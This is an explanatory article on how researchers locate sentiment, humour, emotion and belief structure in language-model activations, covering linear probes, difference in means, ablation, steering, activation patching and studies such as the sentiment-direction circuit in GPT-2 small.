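# How language models represent sentiment, humour and the structure of human beliefs

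## What does it mean for a language model to represent a point of view?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from everything before it. It learns from text by people who praise, mock, joke and argue, and representing those attitudes improves its predictions. For example, a film review with a scathing first paragraph rarely ends in a recommendation. Researchers examine the numbers a network computes as it processes a sentence to see whether sentiment, humour or political belief appears there in a regular form. Most of this work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal mechanisms relate to its behaviour, which Barez, Wu and colleagues survey in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

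### Whose point of view

Take the sentence "The senator kept every promise he ever made to his donors." A model could store several different things about it.

One is the tone of the text. The words are mostly approving but the remark as a whole is mockery, and both are true whoever reads it. Tone also includes the writer's low opinion of the senator. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2025) treats sentiment, humour and stance (the writer's position for or against something) as separate tasks. This sentence shows why, since it uses words of praise to make a joke that is also an attack.

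A model could also store a reaction, such as how funny readers find the line, but that depends on which readers are meant. Suppose ten people rate it from 1 to 5. Five support the senator and give it 1, 1, 1, 1 and 4. The other five oppose him and give it 5, 5, 5, 5 and 2. The average rating is 3, which nobody gave. The group averages, 1.6 for supporters and 4.4 for opponents, are much closer to most people's ratings, but they miss the supporter who gave a 4 and the opponent who gave a 2 by 2.4 points each. A model might therefore store the average reaction without distinguishing the two groups, or store both groups' reactions and still be wrong about a particular person.

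The stance the model itself expresses is separate from all of these. When a user asks for its opinion of the senator, a chat model may praise him, criticise him or decline to take sides, and its activations can still represent the sentence as mockery. A persona prompt (an instruction to answer as a given kind of person) may change the answer, and the output is then the model's attempt to give that group's view in the first person.

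A study's labels determine whose point of view it measures. If researchers sort jokes by the average of many ratings, they can at best find the average reader's amusement represented in the model. They need ratings split by group to find a group's reaction, and many ratings from one person to find that person's.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The splits can look odd. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a browser tool for people with no training in the field, gives the example of "Colosseum", which one version of Meta's Llama 3.1 splits into four tokens. A model then turns each token into a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at a given token and layer is called an activation.

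Each layer of a transformer, the standard design for language models, has two parts. Attention brings in information from other token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms what is at each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it, so that, if one leaves out some rescaling steps, as Barez and colleagues do,

new activation = old activation + attention output + MLP output.

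Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The activation at layer 20 is the token's starting vector plus everything the layers up to that point have added. If layer 5 adds a signal of mockery, that signal is still available at layer 20 unless something in between cancels it.

Each position in the text can attend only to itself and to earlier positions. The model's activations at "promise" are therefore identical whether the sentence goes on to "donors" or to "voters". They can reflect the joke only from "donors" onwards, which is one reason researchers often read activations at the last token of a text.

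### Concepts as directions

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that a model stores a concept as a direction in the space of its activations. A direction works like "north" on a map. A single number gives how far north a place is, but two places equally far north may still be far apart from east to west. If sentiment is a direction, how far an activation extends along it (its projection) gives the strength of the sentiment, and adding more of the direction should make the text that follows more positive.

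The idea goes back to word vectors. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman", as though one gender vector separated both pairs. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that such results can be fragile, with one well-known set of word vectors solving 75% of the analogies in an early test but fewer than 30% in a larger one.

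Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three claims that people call the linear representation hypothesis. The first is that the vector from "man" to "woman" points in the same direction as the vector from "king" to "queen", and so on for similar pairs. The second, about measurement, is that a weighted sum of the activation's numbers gives the probability that, say, the output will be in French. The third, about intervention, is that adding a vector to the activation switches the output from English to French and changes nothing else.

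For the last layer, the link between pairs and measurement takes one line of algebra. The model scores each candidate next word by multiplying the context's final vector, λ, with a vector γ that belongs to the word, and the probability of the word is proportional to exp(λ·γ). If the only candidates are "queen" and "king", the logarithm of the odds is

λ·γ(queen) − λ·γ(king) = λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king)).

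The difference between the two word vectors is a direction that measures how strongly the context favours "queen". The same holds for "wonderful" and "terrible". Under the hypothesis, another such pair, such as "superb" and "awful", gives the same direction, but this does not follow from the algebra and has to be tested empirically.

The proof also covers only the last layer. In experiments, the clearest directions tend to appear in the middle layers, where no such proof applies. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem.

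The strong version of the hypothesis, that every concept a network uses is a direction, is almost certainly false, since researchers have found, for example, that some models place the days of the week on a circle. In the weak version, only some concepts are directions. Film-review sentiment and liberal or conservative perspective are among the candidates with evidence behind them. Lee and colleagues object that the weak version is close to unfalsifiable, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample was not one of the "some". They would have every claim name the model, layer, concept and dataset, which seems right. One of their examples shows how much the result can depend on the choice of concept. OthelloGPT is a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers trained to tell from its activations whether a square held a black or a white stone were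 right only 62–75% of the time. When researchers labelled the stones "mine" or "yours" instead, accuracy reached 99% at the fourth layer, because the model stores the board relative to a player.

Park and colleagues define a concept as anything that one can vary in isolation, as one can change a sentence from English to French and keep its meaning. Attitudes can be hard to separate in this way. Replacing "donors" with "voters" in the senator sentence removes both the mockery and the joke. Humour and hostility may well be separate concepts in general, but there is no simple way to remove one from this sentence and keep the other.

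### The tools

Researchers use three methods to find a direction. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier or regression that learns from labelled examples to predict a property from a weighted sum of activations. *Difference in means* is simpler, and subtracts the average activations of one class of texts from those of the opposite class. A *sparse autoencoder feature* is one of a large set of directions learned by a second network, which is trained to reconstruct activations using only a few of these directions at a time. The second network is not given concepts to look for, so researchers name each feature afterwards, usually from the texts on which it is most active.

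The other methods intervene on the model while it runs. *Ablation* removes a component or a direction from the activations to see what the model can no longer do. *Steering* adds a multiple of a direction to the activations to see whether the output changes accordingly.

*Activation patching* replaces part of an activation with its value from another input. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the Colosseum sentence again with one activation copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that activation carried the information that separates the two sentences. The "donors" and "voters" sentences could be paired in the same way, with a follow-up such as "This remark about the senator is" added to each for the model to complete.

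A probe can show that a property is readable at some layer, but testing whether the model uses that property requires an intervention.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Two coordinates are enough to do the arithmetic by hand. Say that a model gives two positive texts the activations (3, 1) and (2, 2), and two negative texts (−1, 1) and (−2, 2). The positive texts average (2.5, 1.5) and the negative ones (−1.5, 1.5), so the difference in means is

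(2.5, 1.5) − (−1.5, 1.5) = (4, 0).

The direction lies along the first axis. The second coordinate drops out because both classes have the same average there.

We classify a new text by shrinking the direction to length one, which gives (1, 0), and projecting the text onto it. The projection is the text's first coordinate. The two class averages project to 2.5 and −1.5, so their midpoint is 0.5. A new text at (1, 5) projects to 1, which is slightly above 0.5, so it counts as positive.

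Ablating the direction means subtracting each activation's projection onto it. For the new text, this gives (1, 5) − 1 × (1, 0) = (0, 5).

| Text | Activation | Projection | After ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | (3, 1) | 3 | (0, 1) |
| Positive | (2, 2) | 2 | (0, 2) |
| Negative | (−1, 1) | −1 | (0, 1) |
| Negative | (−2, 2) | −2 | (0, 2) |
| New text | (1, 5) | 1 | (0, 5) |

After ablation, the two positive texts coincide with the two negative ones, so no classifier could tell them apart. Real activations are rarely this simple, and other directions may still carry some of the information.

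Ablation has removed the information without making the text neutral. The projection is now zero, which lies below the midpoint, so the old classifier would label the new text negative. To make the text neutral, one would set the projection to 0.5 and get (0.5, 5).

To steer the model, the experimenter adds a multiple of (4, 0) to the original activation. A multiple of −0.5 moves the new text's activation to (1, 5) − (2, 0) = (−1, 5), well on the negative side, and a multiple of +0.5 moves it to (3, 5). In a real model, the altered vector passes through the remaining layers, and the experimenter checks whether the continuation turns hostile or warm.

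Suppose the second axis tracks irony. The new text then has mildly approving words and far more irony than any of the four texts used to compute the direction, roughly as one would expect of the senator sentence. The classifier labels it positive regardless of the 5. If the two negative examples had been sarcastic, at (−1, 5) and (−2, 6), the difference in means would have been (4, −4). Multiplied with that direction, the new text scores −16, below the midpoint's −12, so it would be classified as negative. Park and colleagues describe the equivalent risk for probes. If the French texts in a dataset were mostly about men, a probe for French could also learn to respond to texts about men.

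### Why humour is harder than sentiment, and belief structure harder still

All of this depends on someone sorting texts into two groups. For sentiment that is usually possible. Annotators disagree about some texts, as Song and colleagues point out, but they only have to decide whether a text is favourable or unfavourable, and most readers of a product review will give the same answer. In such cases the tone of the text and the average reader's judgement of it are nearly the same, so a researcher loses little by treating them as one. Sarcasm is an exception. Song and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, roughly matched people at classifying sentiment and political stance but had trouble with sarcasm.

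People disagree about how to sort texts by humour. The ten readers gave the senator sentence an average rating of 3, the same as a mild pun that all ten rated 3. Sorting by average puts both in the same group, so a direction built from those groups doesn't capture the disagreement over the senator sentence. One could instead sort the texts separately for each reader and build a direction from each person's ratings, but this takes many ratings per person, and the model may not store anything that corresponds to one person's taste.

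Belief structure is the pattern of which beliefs tend to go together in the same people. A sentence such as "Taxes should be lower" has a tone and a stance but no belief structure, and a collection of texts does not contain one either. For example, two towns might each have four residents. In the first, two people want both lower taxes and stricter border controls, and the other two want neither. In the second, two people want only lower taxes and two want only stricter border controls. Half of each town supports each policy, so a survey that reported each question separately would show no difference between the towns. Yet a resident's view on taxes perfectly predicts their view on borders in both towns, in opposite directions. Detecting this difference requires the same people's answers to several questions.

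Inside a model, too, belief structure would have to be a relation between representations, for instance a small angle between the directions for two opinions. But Park and colleagues show that stretching and skewing the space of final-layer vectors, with a compensating change to the word vectors, can change the angles while leaving every prediction the same. Training therefore does not determine which concepts are close together, and the researcher has to choose how to measure closeness. Park and colleagues choose a measure that puts concepts at right angles if they can vary independently. Lee and colleagues cite later work that weakens the evidence for this choice, because even random directions are nearly at right angles in a space with thousands of dimensions.

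A belief structure describes what is usual in a population. A model that had learned only the first town's pattern would predict that anyone in favour of lower taxes also wants stricter border controls, and would be wrong about every resident of the second town. Lincroft and colleagues explain that on each run a model has only its trained weights and the text of the prompt to work from. If a private person appears nowhere in the training text, anything particular to that person has to come from the prompt, and the model can fill in the rest only from what it has learned about other people.

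## Is sentiment a direction inside the model?

An early experiment found sentiment in a single number inside a language model, which is even simpler than a direction. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained the model on 82 million Amazon product reviews. It was a recurrent network, a design older than the transformer. It processed text one byte (usually one character) at a time and carried everything it retained forward in a list of 4,096 numbers, or units. They trained it only to predict the next byte and gave it no labels showing which reviews were favourable.

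Radford and colleagues then ran labelled film reviews from the Internet Movie Database (IMDB) through the network and examined which units helped a classifier tell positive reviews from negative ones. A threshold on the value of a single unit classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that could use all 4,096 units.

They also held the unit at a fixed value while the network wrote reviews. At +1 it produced lines such as "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 it produced mostly complaints. Some of the negative reviews still contained praise. The researchers suggest this may reflect the training data, which had more than five times as many five-star as one-star reviews.

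They leave open why the network stored sentiment in a single unit. Sentiment helps to predict the rest of a review, and this type of network updates its units one by one, which may make a concept more likely to end up in one unit. They also expect the result to depend on the training text, and think it unrealistic to expect a network trained on novels to preserve the exact sentiment of a review.

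Each layer of a transformer reads from the residual stream and adds to it through weighted sums of all its coordinates, so no single coordinate has a special role. If a transformer stores sentiment along one direction, that direction probably combines many coordinates, and researchers have to search for it.

### Five ways of finding the direction

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues carried out this search in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023). They studied GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, and two Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. A revised version, *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (2024), extends some of the tests to newer models.

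They generated short film reviews from a template: "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it. Conclusion: This movie is". The adjective and the verb are either both positive ("incredible", "enjoyed") or both negative ("horrible", "hated"), and the model should continue with a word such as "great" or "terrible". Of their 85 adjectives, they used 55 to find the direction and kept 30 for testing. They recorded the activation at the adjective and derived a direction from it in five ways:

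- Difference in means compares the average activations of the positive and the negative adjectives.
- Logistic regression is a linear probe, and its weights give the direction.
- K-means receives no labels. It sorts the activations into two clusters, and the direction runs from the centre of one to the centre of the other.
- Principal component analysis (PCA) also receives no labels, and picks the direction along which the activations vary most.
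- Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks at the model's output. It adjusts a direction step by step until swapping values along it between positive and negative reviews changes the model's next word as much as possible.

Tigges and colleagues compared the directions using the cosine between each pair, which is 100% if they point the same way and 0% if they are at right angles. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the cosines ranged from 72.6% (DAS and K-means) to 99.1% (logistic regression and difference in means). The cosine between a random direction and any of these never exceeded 2.4%. They conclude that all five methods approximate the same direction.

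That conclusion fits some models better than others. Even a cosine of 72.6% corresponds to an angle of about 43 degrees. In the newer models that Tigges and colleagues added in 2024, DAS and K-means agree less, with a cosine of 58.5% in Qwen 1.8B, 55.0% in Gemma 2B and 29.5% in StableLM 3B, where the two directions are about 73 degrees apart. That is still far closer than chance would produce, but it is hard to call them the same direction.

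### What the direction tracks

A direction built from a few dozen adjectives might only separate those adjectives. Tigges and colleagues therefore took tokens from ordinary web text that fell in the top and bottom 0.1% along the direction in GPT-2 small's first layer. They asked GPT-4 to label such tokens, in context, as positive, neutral or negative. Depending on the method used to find the direction, its classifications matched GPT-4's labels for 78% (K-means) to 89% (logistic regression) of them. The 2024 version of the paper gives 80.8% to 90.5%, but it prints the same five figures for GPT-2 small and Pythia 2.8B, which looks like a copying error.

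GPT-4's labels had only a cursory human check, and the test covers only the extremes. Most tokens in between were neutral, with no gradual scale from bad to good. So the direction picks out strongly loaded words, but this test does not show that it measures how favourable a mildly favourable word is.

Negation is a harder test because a negated word's sentiment depends on the words before it. In "You never fail. Don't doubt it. I don't like you", "fail" and "doubt" start on the negative side in GPT-2 small and move to the positive side after a few layers, while "like" moves the other way. Tigges and colleagues wrote 27 examples of this kind and compared the negated word's position along the direction at layers 1 and 10. The word changed sides in 78% of the examples with the PCA direction, 89% with difference in means, 96% with K-means and DAS, and 100% with logistic regression. By the later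 layers, a word's position along the direction evidently reflects the phrase it is in as well as its dictionary meaning.

Some individual neurons seem to contribute to this. One neuron in layer 3 of GPT-2 small, whose output is closely aligned with the sentiment axis, responds to "hesitate" after a negation. The researchers traced its inputs for "I would not hesitate" and "I would always hesitate" and found an attention component in layer 1 that attends from "hesitate" to "not" in the first phrase, but not to "always" in the second. They describe such examples as anecdotal.

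The direction may also extend beyond English. In the middle layers of Pythia 2.8B, the direction built from English adjectives gave plausible values for words in the French opening of *Harry Potter*.

### Swapping sentiment between reviews

To see whether the models use the direction, Tigges and colleagues patched activations along it. Ordinary activation patching replaces a whole activation, while directional patching replaces only its projection. If a and b are the activations of two reviews and d is a direction of length one, the patched activation is

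a − (a·d)d + (b·d)d.

In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, d was (1, 0). Patching the negative text (−2, 2) with the value from the positive text (3, 1) gives (3, 2). The result has the positive text's sentiment and the negative text's second coordinate.

The researchers first did this on template reviews with adjectives they had held back. They then used the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of 10,662 one-sentence film reviews in which people have labelled every phrase. They dropped the 17% of phrases that Pythia 1.4B misclassified and formed 460 pairs from the rest, each with two phrases of equal length and opposite sentiment. They put each phrase into a prompt ending in "Review Sentiment:" and measured the logit difference, which is the gap between the model's scores for "Positive" and "Negative".

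The table shows the results for Pythia 1.4B at the best layer for each method. An output flips when the other answer takes the lead. In the last column, 100% means the other answer is now ahead by as much as the original one was.

| Direction | Template outputs flipped | Treebank outputs flipped | Average shift on Treebank |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 100.0% | 53.5% | 47.0% |
| Difference in means | 81.8% | 17.4% | 27.5% |
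| Logistic regression | 86.4% | 16.8% | 30.8% |
| K-means | 72.7% | 14.8% | 22.1% |
| PCA | 72.7% | 12.3% | 17.8% |
| Random | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.1% |

Editing one layer along a single direction learned from template sentences changes more than half of the model's answers about real reviews. Editing along random directions has almost no effect. K-means supposedly finds the same direction, but editing along its version flips only 14.8% of the answers.

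Unlike the other methods, DAS is trained to find a direction that changes the model's output. A direction that separates positive from negative words well may not be the one that most affects the answer. DAS also uses labels, which K-means does not, but labels alone are unlikely to explain this gap, because logistic regression and difference in means use them too and do barely better than K-means.

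The flip rates also exaggerate the gap between DAS and K-means. The average shift for DAS is about twice that for K-means (47.0% compared with 22.1%), but its flip rate is nearly four times as high because an output flips only once the shift exceeds 50%. If "Positive" leads by 4 points, a 47.0% shift reduces the lead to about 0.2, so many reviews with a slightly larger shift will flip. A 22.1% shift leaves a lead of about 2.2.

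An imperfect match between the directions could explain a difference of this size. Suppose that only the DAS direction affects the answer, and that positive and negative reviews differ only along it. Patching along a direction whose cosine with the DAS direction is c would then have c² times the effect of patching along the DAS direction itself. The cosine measured in GPT-2 small is 72.6%, which gives a c² of 53%, and K-means achieves 47% of the DAS shift. This is only a rough check, because the cosine and the 47% come from different models, but the gap is compatible with a single direction that K-means finds imprecisely.

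A less favourable explanation is that DAS found a way to change the output that the model does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how a direction can combine two parts of the activation. One varies between the texts but has no effect on the output, and the other could affect the output but normally stays inactive. Patching along that direction activates the second part. Patching the whole activation as well can reveal the problem. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a case from another task in which patching a misleading direction lowered the logit difference by 46.7%, whereas patching the entire MLP output changed it by only about 8%. Tigges and colleagues list no whole-activation result next to their 53.5%, but they acknowledge the risk and include logistic regression as a sanity check. Its 16.8% is the more cautious estimate of how often the direction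 decides the answer.

They also tested whether sentiment needs more than one dimension by letting DAS search for a plane or a three-dimensional space. The flip rate on the Treebank fell from 53.5% with one dimension to 49.0% with two and 39.4% with three. This suggests that one dimension captures what the template reviews and the real ones have in common. It doesn't rule out further dimensions that play no part in the template reviews.

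The direction can also steer text. The researchers gave GPT-2 small a prompt in which someone loved a film, then added increasingly large negative multiples of the direction to the model's first layer. The continuations gradually became more hostile but remained reasonably coherent.

### The nine-head circuit

These experiments don't show how sentiment gets from the adjective to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts "great" or "terrible". Transformers move information between positions through attention. Each attention layer contains several heads, and each head copies information from certain earlier positions. Researchers name heads by layer and number, so head 7.1 is head 1 in layer 7.

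Tigges and colleagues worked backwards from the output of GPT-2 small using path patching, which replaces only the signal that one component sends to another. The four heads with the largest direct effect on the answer were 8.5, 9.2, 10.1 and 10.4. At the final word, "is", three of them attended mainly to the adjective and the verb. Head 8.5 attended mainly to the second "movie", the one in "This movie is", and 9.2 attended partly to it.

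"Movie" has no sentiment of its own, so other heads must have put it there. The researchers traced the inputs of 8.5 and 9.2 and found heads 7.1 and 7.5, which look from the second "movie" back at the adjective and the verb. Patching the signals that these two heads send through 8.5 and 9.2 shifted the logit difference by 7% and 4%. A lower threshold for inclusion added three weaker heads, for a total of nine. In order of processing, the circuit works as follows:

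1. At the second "movie", heads 6.4, 7.1 and 7.5 collect sentiment from the adjective and the verb and store it there.
2. At "is", heads 8.5 and 9.10 read this stored summary.
3. Head 9.2 reads both the summary and the original words.
4. Heads 10.1, 10.4 and 11.9 read mainly the original words.

As a check, the researchers patched the whole circuit at the adjective and the verb. Replacing the activations in every direction flipped 97% of the outputs and reduced the logit difference by 75%. Replacing them along the sentiment direction alone flipped 58.3% and reduced it by 54.8%. One dimension therefore accounts for most of the circuit's effect. Here the single direction has a smaller effect than the whole activation, as it should if it works through the model's normal pathway.

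### Two characters, two attitudes

Tigges and colleagues use the term "summarization motif" for a model's storing of sentiment on neutral words. The motif matters more when a text contains several attitudes. In one of their two-character stories, Carl hates parties and avoids them, while Jack loves parties and joins them. Both are invited to a gala, and the prompt ends "Jack feels very". The model should prefer "excited" to "nervous", and the reverse if the prompt asks about Carl.

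The two characters always disagree, so the model can't rely on the overall tone of the story and has to connect each attitude with the right name. Pythia 2.8B was the smallest model the researchers found that could do this.

Path patching again showed that the information passes through intermediate positions. The heads that determine the answer attend mostly to the repeated name ("Jack" in "Jack feels very") and to "feels". At those two positions, other heads attend back to the comma after the character's first clause, "Jack loves parties". The comma holds a summary of the clause, and the model copies it to the name and then to the answer. The researchers did not work out the full circuit, including how the heads select the right character's comma.

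To measure how much sentiment information passes through punctuation, the researchers took a story and a copy with "loves" and "hates" exchanged, and patched what the heads copy from certain positions. They kept the attention patterns fixed so that the heads could not attend to other positions instead. In this model, patching only the commas and full stops lowered the logit difference by 37%, about as much as patching only the clauses before the commas (38%). Patching everything lowered it by 75%.

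The effect of the full stops relative to the phrases before them grows with distance. When the researchers inserted irrelevant sentences about the characters' hats, it rose from 0.29 with no added text to 0.63 with 10 tokens, 0.92 with 18 and 1.15 with 22.

Tigges and colleagues repeated the punctuation experiment in six other models from the Pythia, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families. Patching punctuation alone had a substantial effect in all of them, from 36% in Qwen 7B to 100% in Mistral 7B, where patching the clauses alone had an effect of only 16%. The separate effects do not always add up to the combined effect, as they did in the first model (38% and 37% made 75%). In Qwen 7B, patching the clauses alone had an effect of 32% and punctuation alone 36%, but patching everything had an effect of 145%, so much of the effect appears only when both change together.

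In these stories, a model can keep two attitudes apart and retrieve the right one for a named character. This is a very simple case, because the text states both attitudes outright and they are always opposites.

### Removing the direction from real reviews

The same pattern appears in real reviews. The researchers took Treebank reviews that contained at least one comma and that Pythia 2.8B classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. They then ablated the DAS direction at every token in every layer by replacing each projection with its average over the dataset. They didn't use zero because it could have made the texts look negative.

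Ablating the sentiment direction reduced the model's accuracy from 100% to 62%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model lost 76% of its advantage over chance. Ablating random directions changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. When the researchers ablated the sentiment direction only at commas, accuracy fell to 82%, which is a loss of 36% of the advantage, even though they had not selected reviews in which commas follow emotional phrases.

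They infer that nearly half of the direction's contribution passes through commas, since 18 is almost half of 38. The commas clearly matter, but the logit difference suggests that their share is smaller, about a quarter. It fell by 71% with the direction removed everywhere and by 18% with the direction removed at commas.

Nearly everything the commas contribute to this task seems to lie along the sentiment direction. Replacing the entire activation at each comma with the average comma activation lowered accuracy by 19 points, only one point more than removing that direction alone.

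The direction also matters in longer texts. On 2,000 IMDB reviews, most of them several sentences long, removing it everywhere reduced accuracy from 100% to 57%, a loss of 86% of the margin over chance.

### How far the evidence reaches

Starting from 100% makes these losses easy to read, but the researchers had to exclude every review that the model got wrong, probably including many of the ironic, mixed or ambiguous ones. The results therefore cover only reviews that the models can already classify, and it remains unclear whether the same direction is involved when they fail.

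Most of the detailed evidence also comes from models that were small even by 2023 standards, and nearly all of it concerns films. Tigges and colleagues wonder whether they found a universal sentiment direction or only the main component shared by several more specific directions. For instance, approval of a film and approval of a person might have partly separate directions.

The experiments also cannot settle whether sentiment is one axis from negative to positive or two separate directions, one for positive words and one for negative words. The researchers also found a direction that marks words as emotionally loaded, whether positive or negative. If x is that direction and y runs from negative to positive, then x + y is a direction for positive words and x − y is a direction for negative words. Either pair can be computed from the other, so the researchers consider the distinction not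 well defined.

The Treebank labels also limit the conclusions to the tone that most readers would recognise.

### Probing newer models

Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, looked for sentiment in each layer of three newer Meta models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They trained twelve kinds of classifier on the models' activations for three sets of film reviews and a set of texts labelled with six emotions. They did not test whether the models use the information the classifiers detected.

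Using activations from the last token, the best classifiers distinguished positive from negative reviews with about 90% accuracy in the middle layers of all three models. Simple linear classifiers were among the best, as one would expect if sentiment is a direction.

Combining activations from all tokens, for example by averaging them, often gave higher accuracy than using the last token alone. On IMDB, it raised accuracy from 92.7% to 95.8% in the 8B model and from 90.1% to 94.0% in the 1B model. This fits the finding that models store sentiment information at words and punctuation throughout a text and carry only part of it to the last token.

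Combining tokens also changes which layer looks best. Di Palma and colleagues' highest score for the 8B model on Treebank reviews, 96.05%, came from layer 3, with layer 14 almost level at 95.99%, although they conclude that sentiment is clearest in the middle layers. Layer 3 probably does well because a classifier with access to every token can detect emotional words that early, whereas the last token contains their sentiment only after attention has moved it there.

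The same issue may explain a disagreement about which layers best reveal emotions. Di Palma and colleagues found joy, anger, fear and the other emotions easiest to read in the earliest layers, with up to 86.9% accuracy in the 8B model. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a peak around the middle, at layer 10 of 16 in the 1B model, but its main results use only the last token. When Di Palma and colleagues used only the last token in the 1B model, their best result for emotions came from layer 7, whereas layers 1 and 10 tied for best when they combined all tokens.

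Linear probes can also detect sentiment in diffusion language models, which fill in many positions over repeated steps instead of writing from left to right. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) reports probe accuracies of up to 83–85% in two models with 124 million parameters, and of 97–98% in two with 7 and 8 billion.

Di Palma and colleagues also asked the models directly whether each review was positive or negative. On the Treebank, the 8B model answered correctly 93.4% of the time, close to the 96.05% of the best probe. The 1B model was right only 72.1% of the time, although a probe on its activations reached 94.5%. When asked to reason step by step, the 1B model was right 49.9% of the time, no better than guessing. The comparison is not quite fair, since the probe was trained on thousands of labelled reviews and the small model may have struggled with the instructions. Still, the small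 model's activations contained far more information about sentiment than its answers did.

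## What does a single sentiment direction leave out?

A complaint can be formal or chatty, angry or sad, and it can express the writer's own feelings or describe someone else's. A sentiment direction puts all of these on the negative side. If the model represents the differences between them, it must do so elsewhere in its activations.

### One event in eight styles

In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared texts about the same event to separate sentiment from style. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o invent 300 everyday events, each with a good and a bad outcome. GPT-4o then wrote eight versions of each outcome, four in different tones (formal, casual, enthusiastic and restrained) and four for different audiences (specialists, the general public, children and peers). In one event, a restaurant changes the time of a reservation.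 The formal complaint says the restaurant's notice "was inadequately communicated", while the casual one begins "We got a confusing message". After filtering, 221 events remained, giving 3,536 texts.

The researchers ran the texts through versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each event and style, they subtracted the negative text's activation from the positive text's. They averaged these differences over 155 events to get a shared sentiment direction, which they tested on 33 other events.

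The average difference for the test events pointed almost the same way as the shared direction, with median cosines of 0.953 to 0.975 depending on the model and the method of combining tokens. But the shared direction accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of a typical individual difference, which puts the two about 57 to 65 degrees apart.

### Why the average looks so simple

Both results can be true because averaging cancels whatever varies from text to text. Suppose that four positive-negative differences are

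(1, 2, 0), (1, −2, 0), (1, 0, 2) and (1, 0, −2).

Each of the four vectors has a squared length of 1 + 4 = 5. The first axis contributes 1 of that 5, so the shared direction accounts for 20% of each vector's squared length. Yet the average of the four vectors is (1, 0, 0), which has a cosine of 1 with the first axis.

In real data, the other components cancel only partly. If they are unrelated to one another, averaging n differences divides their squared length by n. The test average for tone covers 33 events in four tones, or 132 differences. If the squared length of the other components is 4, as in the example, averaging leaves 4/132 ≈ 0.03, and the cosine is 1/√1.03 ≈ 0.985. But the four versions of an event have a lot in common. If their other components were identical, only 33 would be independent, so averaging would leave 4/33 ≈ 0.12 and the cosine would be 1/√1.12 ≈ 0.94.

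The measured cosines lie between these two values, so we should expect a cosine of about 0.96 even when four fifths of each individual difference lies outside the shared direction.

### What tone changes

Some of the remainder depends on style. Du and colleagues removed the shared direction from each difference and assigned what was left to the tone with the closest average. They did the same for audience. As a baseline, they shuffled the labels many times and took the 95th percentile of the resulting accuracies. Accuracy with the real labels was 11 to 36 percentage points above this baseline for tone and 5 to 33 points above it for audience.

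This is surprising because both texts in a pair have the same tone, so a signal such as "this text is formal" should largely cancel in the subtraction. The remaining effect of tone is that moving from a bad outcome to a good one changes the activations somewhat differently in a formal text than in a casual one.

The researchers also erased the three dimensions in which the average remainders for the four tones differ. This reduced their measures of tone structure to 46–54% of the original values, and the same procedure for audience left 54–64%. Erasing three random dimensions had almost no effect. Because they erased the dimensions from stored activations after the model had run, the experiment tests what the activations contain, not whether the model uses that information. It also doesn't measure how much of the remainder comes from style, and much of it may reflect the event or the choice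 of words.

In a separate experiment, Du and colleagues steered Llama's tone. They computed a direction for each tone and removed any component along the sentiment direction. They then prompted Llama for a sentence in one tone and added the direction for another while it wrote. GPT-4o compared the steered sentences blind with four kinds of control, including unsteered sentences and sentences steered towards a wrong tone. It judged the steered sentence closer to the target tone in 92.8% of 608 comparisons. Of the 152 steered sentences, 150 (98.7%) kept the good or bad outcome specified in the prompt. The direction between casual and formal also put 18 of 20 pairs of human-written sentences in the right order.

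This shows that one can change the tone without changing the sentiment. The researchers averaged each tone direction over positive and negative texts, which cancels the interaction between tone and sentiment, so the result is not evidence that this interaction affects what the model writes.

### A map of 171 emotions

Texts on the same side of the sentiment axis can also differ in emotion. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 12 stories for every combination of 100 topics and 171 emotion words, such as "happy" and "desperate", for 205,200 stories in total.

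They then ran the stories through the model and recorded its activations, mostly at a layer about two thirds of the way through. They skipped the first 49 tokens of each story because the emotion might not be apparent yet. For each emotion, they averaged the activations over its 1,200 stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. This is a difference in means, with the other emotions in place of an opposite class. They also removed the directions that explained half of the variation among emotionally neutral dialogues, since these were unlikely to have much to do with emotion.

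The emotion vectors depend on more than emotional words. In one test, a user writes "I feel really great right now", reports taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg of the painkiller Tylenol, and asks for more. The wording is cheerful in both cases, but the higher, life-threatening dose raised activation along the "terrified" vector in the model's later layers.

Principal component analysis of the 171 vectors found a main axis from fear and panic to joy and optimism, which explained 26% of the variation. For the 45 emotions that people had also rated in an earlier psychological study, positions on this axis correlated at r = 0.81 with valence (how pleasant an emotion is). A second axis explained 15% of the variation and correlated at r = 0.66 with arousal (how intense an emotion is). Sadness and anger are both unpleasant, for example, but anger is more intense.

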